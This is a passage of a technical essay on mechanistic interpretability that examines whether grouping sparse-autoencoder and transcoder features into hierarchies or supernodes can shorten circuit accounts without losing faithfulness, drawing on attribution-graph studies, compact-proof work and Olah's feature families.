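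Marks and colleagues also studied sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. They raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. In their summary, they still sorted the nodes into a few groups, such as features that detect the subject's number and features that promote singular or plural verbs.

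### Attribution graphs and supernodes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a relative of the SAE called a *transcoder*, which predicts the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input, instead of reconstructing a single vector. Its learned elements are also called features. The researchers drew an *attribution graph* for each prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each token, along with the input tokens, the likely outputs and the errors. An edge's weight is the earlier feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the later feature.

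These graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. The standard pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Some graphs are too large to compute in full, so in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) the researchers limited attribution to the 7,500 most influential features before any pruning. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt to several sizes:

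| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph.

The researchers then grouped the remaining nodes by hand into *supernodes*. In another acronym prompt, the model had to finish "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes.

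Ameisen and colleagues grouped features into supernodes by context, by effect on the output or by their edges, depending on what they wanted to explain, so a supernode is not necessarily a parent concept with its children. In a text about watches, for example, the same "Digital" features might belong with features for "analog". The researchers also tried clustering the nodes automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

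The researchers tested these groups, called supernodes, by reversing the sign of every activation in one and observing the rest of the model. Suppressing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes "DA", as expected from the graph. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had to add 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the final digit. Suppressing the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92.

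These experiments show that the groups matter to the answer, but they don't test whether the members of a group are interchangeable, because the researchers changed all the members at once. The researchers also chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect. Direct edges were almost certain to pass because the method holds other parts of the model fixed, so the more informative test was whether effects further along matched the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information, and leave measuring the loss to future work.

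### When one edge can replace 256

Suppose a parent with 16 children feeds another parent with 16 children. There are up to $16 \times 16 = 256$ edges between the two sets of children, and the length of the account depends on the pattern in their weights:

| Weights between the children | Statements needed |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| All the same, with three exceptions | 4 |
| Dependent only on the earlier child | 16 |
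| A strength for each earlier child times a sensitivity for each later one | 31 |
| All independent | 256 |

In the last case the hierarchy saves nothing. It can sort the list of edges under headings, but the reader still needs every entry.

Child features with closely related meanings can have very different effects. For example, a model might have 16 features for countries and 16 for their capitals, with each country's feature activating only its own capital's. A single edge from *country* to *capital*, with the average weight, would imply that France activates Lima as strongly as Paris. The rule "each country activates its own capital" is short and accurate, but it depends on which capital belongs to which country, so someone who doesn't know the capitals still needs the list.

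Grouping features by co-activation can be just as misleading. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. These two inputs shouldn't be active together, because a single addition problem has only one pair of final digits. Grouping by meaning could just as well put 6 + 9 with 6 + 8. The reason to group 6 + 9 with 7 + 8 is that both have the same effect on the answer.

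The possible saving also depends on whether the account covers one prompt or many. If siblings are alternatives, as they mostly are in H-SAEs and Tree SAEs, a prompt activates one child on each side, so the graph has a single edge between them and grouping can't shorten it. The 256 edges matter in an account of how the model behaves across many prompts. Supernodes do help with individual prompts, because they group several features that have nearly the same role and are active at once.

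A general account that averages connections at the parent level would also include many that probably have no effect on what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues found many strong connections between features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made the connections easier to interpret. But this weighting also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active alongside it.

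Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, adds more connections. The original attribution graphs took the model's attention patterns as given, so they couldn't explain why the model attended to the right option in a multiple-choice question. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these patterns in terms of features. The strength of attention between two tokens depends on pairs of features, one at each token, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Grouping features could make the account much shorter if the pairs in a group have similar effects.

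### Splitting and absorption in a circuit

If feature splitting replaces every feature with four narrower ones, a general account has four times as many nodes and up to 16 times as many edges. Ameisen and colleagues saw splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku across 12 prompts they wrote that the model completes with "during". No single feature was active on all 12, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. Someone comparing the graphs for the 12 prompts would find no shared node for saying "during", even if the model performs the same step each time.

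A smaller transcoder would have more general features but capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the field probably needs "a hierarchical variant" in which general and specific features coexist. They mention Matryoshka SAEs and meta-SAEs as possible steps toward one.

Absorption can remove the parent feature from the circuit. Suppose the animal concept activates a later feature for *breathes*. For a zebra, the circuit has an edge from *animal* to *breathes*. For an elephant, an elephant feature that has absorbed the animal direction supplies the same input, so the edge starts at *elephant* and the circuit has no *animal* node. The two circuits differ even though the model may have done the same thing in both cases, so a general account needs an exception for every child feature that absorbs its parent.

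Averaging over many inputs can hide those exceptions. Suppose 25 rare animals' features have each absorbed *animal*, and each of these animals makes up 1% of the animal inputs. The *animal* feature then has 75% of the total effect on *breathes*, and each rare animal's feature has 1%. A threshold of 2% would remove all 25 rare features. The circuit would look simple, with one edge from *animal*, but it would miss a quarter of the effect.

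### Testing a hierarchy on a circuit

A direct test would replace the edges between children with edges between their parents and measure how much of the model's behavior is lost:

1. Build a circuit from the child features on a range of prompts and measure its faithfulness.
2. For each pair of parents, give all the edges between their children the same weight.
3. Measure faithfulness again on new prompts.
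4. Repeat the test with random groups of the same sizes, and with groups chosen for their similar effects.

The hierarchy reduces the number of separate weights but makes the account less faithful. Comparing it with random groups shows whether it is better than arbitrary merging. Comparing it with groups chosen by effect shows how much is lost by grouping by meaning.

The prompts have to vary in which children are active, because a test on a single prompt could miss the error from averaging their weights. If two children feed another feature with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, replacing both weights with 0.5 leaves the total input unchanged when the children are equally active. When only the first child is active, with an activation of 1, the input falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

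No direct test of this kind turned up in the 2025 and 2026 work on circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes a related control. It automatically groups features into supernodes, then suppresses the features for one entity and amplifies those for another. It compares the result with an intervention on other features that have the same total influence, which helps separate the effect of the grouping from the effect of changing important nodes. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) proposes breaking attribution graphs down hierarchically. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, lets users define clusters of features, link them by edges and intervene on a whole cluster.

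Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini sort the features of Gemma-2-2B into groups called supernodes, using written descriptions of each feature. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. Given a description of a supernode, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups, 81% to 83% with automatic groups of similar size, and 22% with random groups. The test favors the automatic method because that method groups features by the same kind of description the test uses, while people also consider a feature's position and connections.

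Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model first has to recall Texas. Their method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 cases. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier studies had found.

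*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped nodes by their effects, which is closer to what a shorter account requires. It used neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of learned features, and compared the input tokens each neuron depended on and the outputs it promoted. With 16 groups on the capitals task, only 0.1% of pairs of neurons in the same group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods.

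The groups were still loose. Their *silhouette score*, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. A single weight for each pair of groups would therefore probably misrepresent many of the edges between their members. The score doesn't measure this directly, because it compares the neurons' overall profiles and not their edges. Learned features might also form tighter groups than neurons do.

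### Understanding as a shorter proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) formally connected understanding a model with writing shorter proofs about it. They trained 151 one-layer models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A proof here is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Anyone can prove the exact accuracy by running the model on every input, but a person who knows how the model works can use a shorter calculation.

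The models paid more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copied the number that received the most. Proofs that used more of this knowledge were much shorter but guaranteed less:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Analyze the model's main components separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
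| Also treat small numbers as a group | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The last proof is similar to replacing child features with their parent. It groups the numbers that are far enough below the largest one and assumes the worst case for what the model copies from them. This works because the model gives all of them little attention. The proof also simplifies other parts of the calculation, so grouping isn't the only reason the guarantee is weaker.

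Proofs that used a simplified description of attention tended to give stronger guarantees for models that fitted the description more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* presents such proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation on accuracy and simplicity together. By that standard, a hierarchy would be useful if it gave a shorter proof of the same guarantee.

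Small errors are a serious obstacle to shortening the account. When Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. A hierarchy that ignores small differences between siblings at every layer of a large model could have the same problem. The models Gross and colleagues studied were far simpler than a language model, with a single layer and no learned dictionary of features.

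### Larger structures and rare exceptions

Olah (2023) argued in *Interpretability Dreams* that people can hope to understand a model with millions of features only if the features are organized. His main examples were *feature families*, sets of similar features that differ in a variable such as orientation or color. In the vision models he discussed, the connections between families depended on the same variable. If two families each cover 16 orientations, and the weight between two features depends only on the angle between them, 16 numbers describe all 256 connections.

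This regularity would shorten the account a lot, but it isn't a relation between parent and child features. A single edge between the two families would leave out orientation, which the circuit uses in its computation. Olah's example from language models is neurons for a particular token in a particular language. Token and language vary independently, so the neurons form a product rather than a tree. He called the essay speculative, and most of its evidence came from vision models.

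Olah ultimately wanted to support worst-case claims such as "a model will never lie". He hoped that researchers could check a complete set of features one by one. A claim about a parent would have to hold for every child, and an average can't establish that. Suppose 253 of the 256 edges have weight 1 and the other three have weight −1. The average is 0.98. If one pair is active at a time and every pair is equally common, the parent-level edge has the wrong sign on 1.2% of inputs. Faithfulness would barely change, but those inputs might be the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

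In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for many specific kinds of harm feed into features for harmful requests. This hierarchy looks useful, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" combine features with different roles. They had made similar mistakes with arithmetic, where they could check every case. For example, they thought a feature for 6 + 9 was a general feature for sums ending in 5. They expect more such errors with "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

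These are reasons for caution, not a documented case of grouping hiding a dangerous mechanism. Grouping can also help find one, as when Arora and colleagues identified clusters responsible for harmful medical advice in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Flat graphs can miss rare details too, because pruning removes features with little influence and the features don't capture all of the computation. In one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

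A hierarchical account could reduce the risk by giving the smallest and largest child weights for each parent-level edge, along with the average. In the example with three exceptions, the weights would range from −1 to 1, so a reader would know to look at the children before relying on the average of 0.98.
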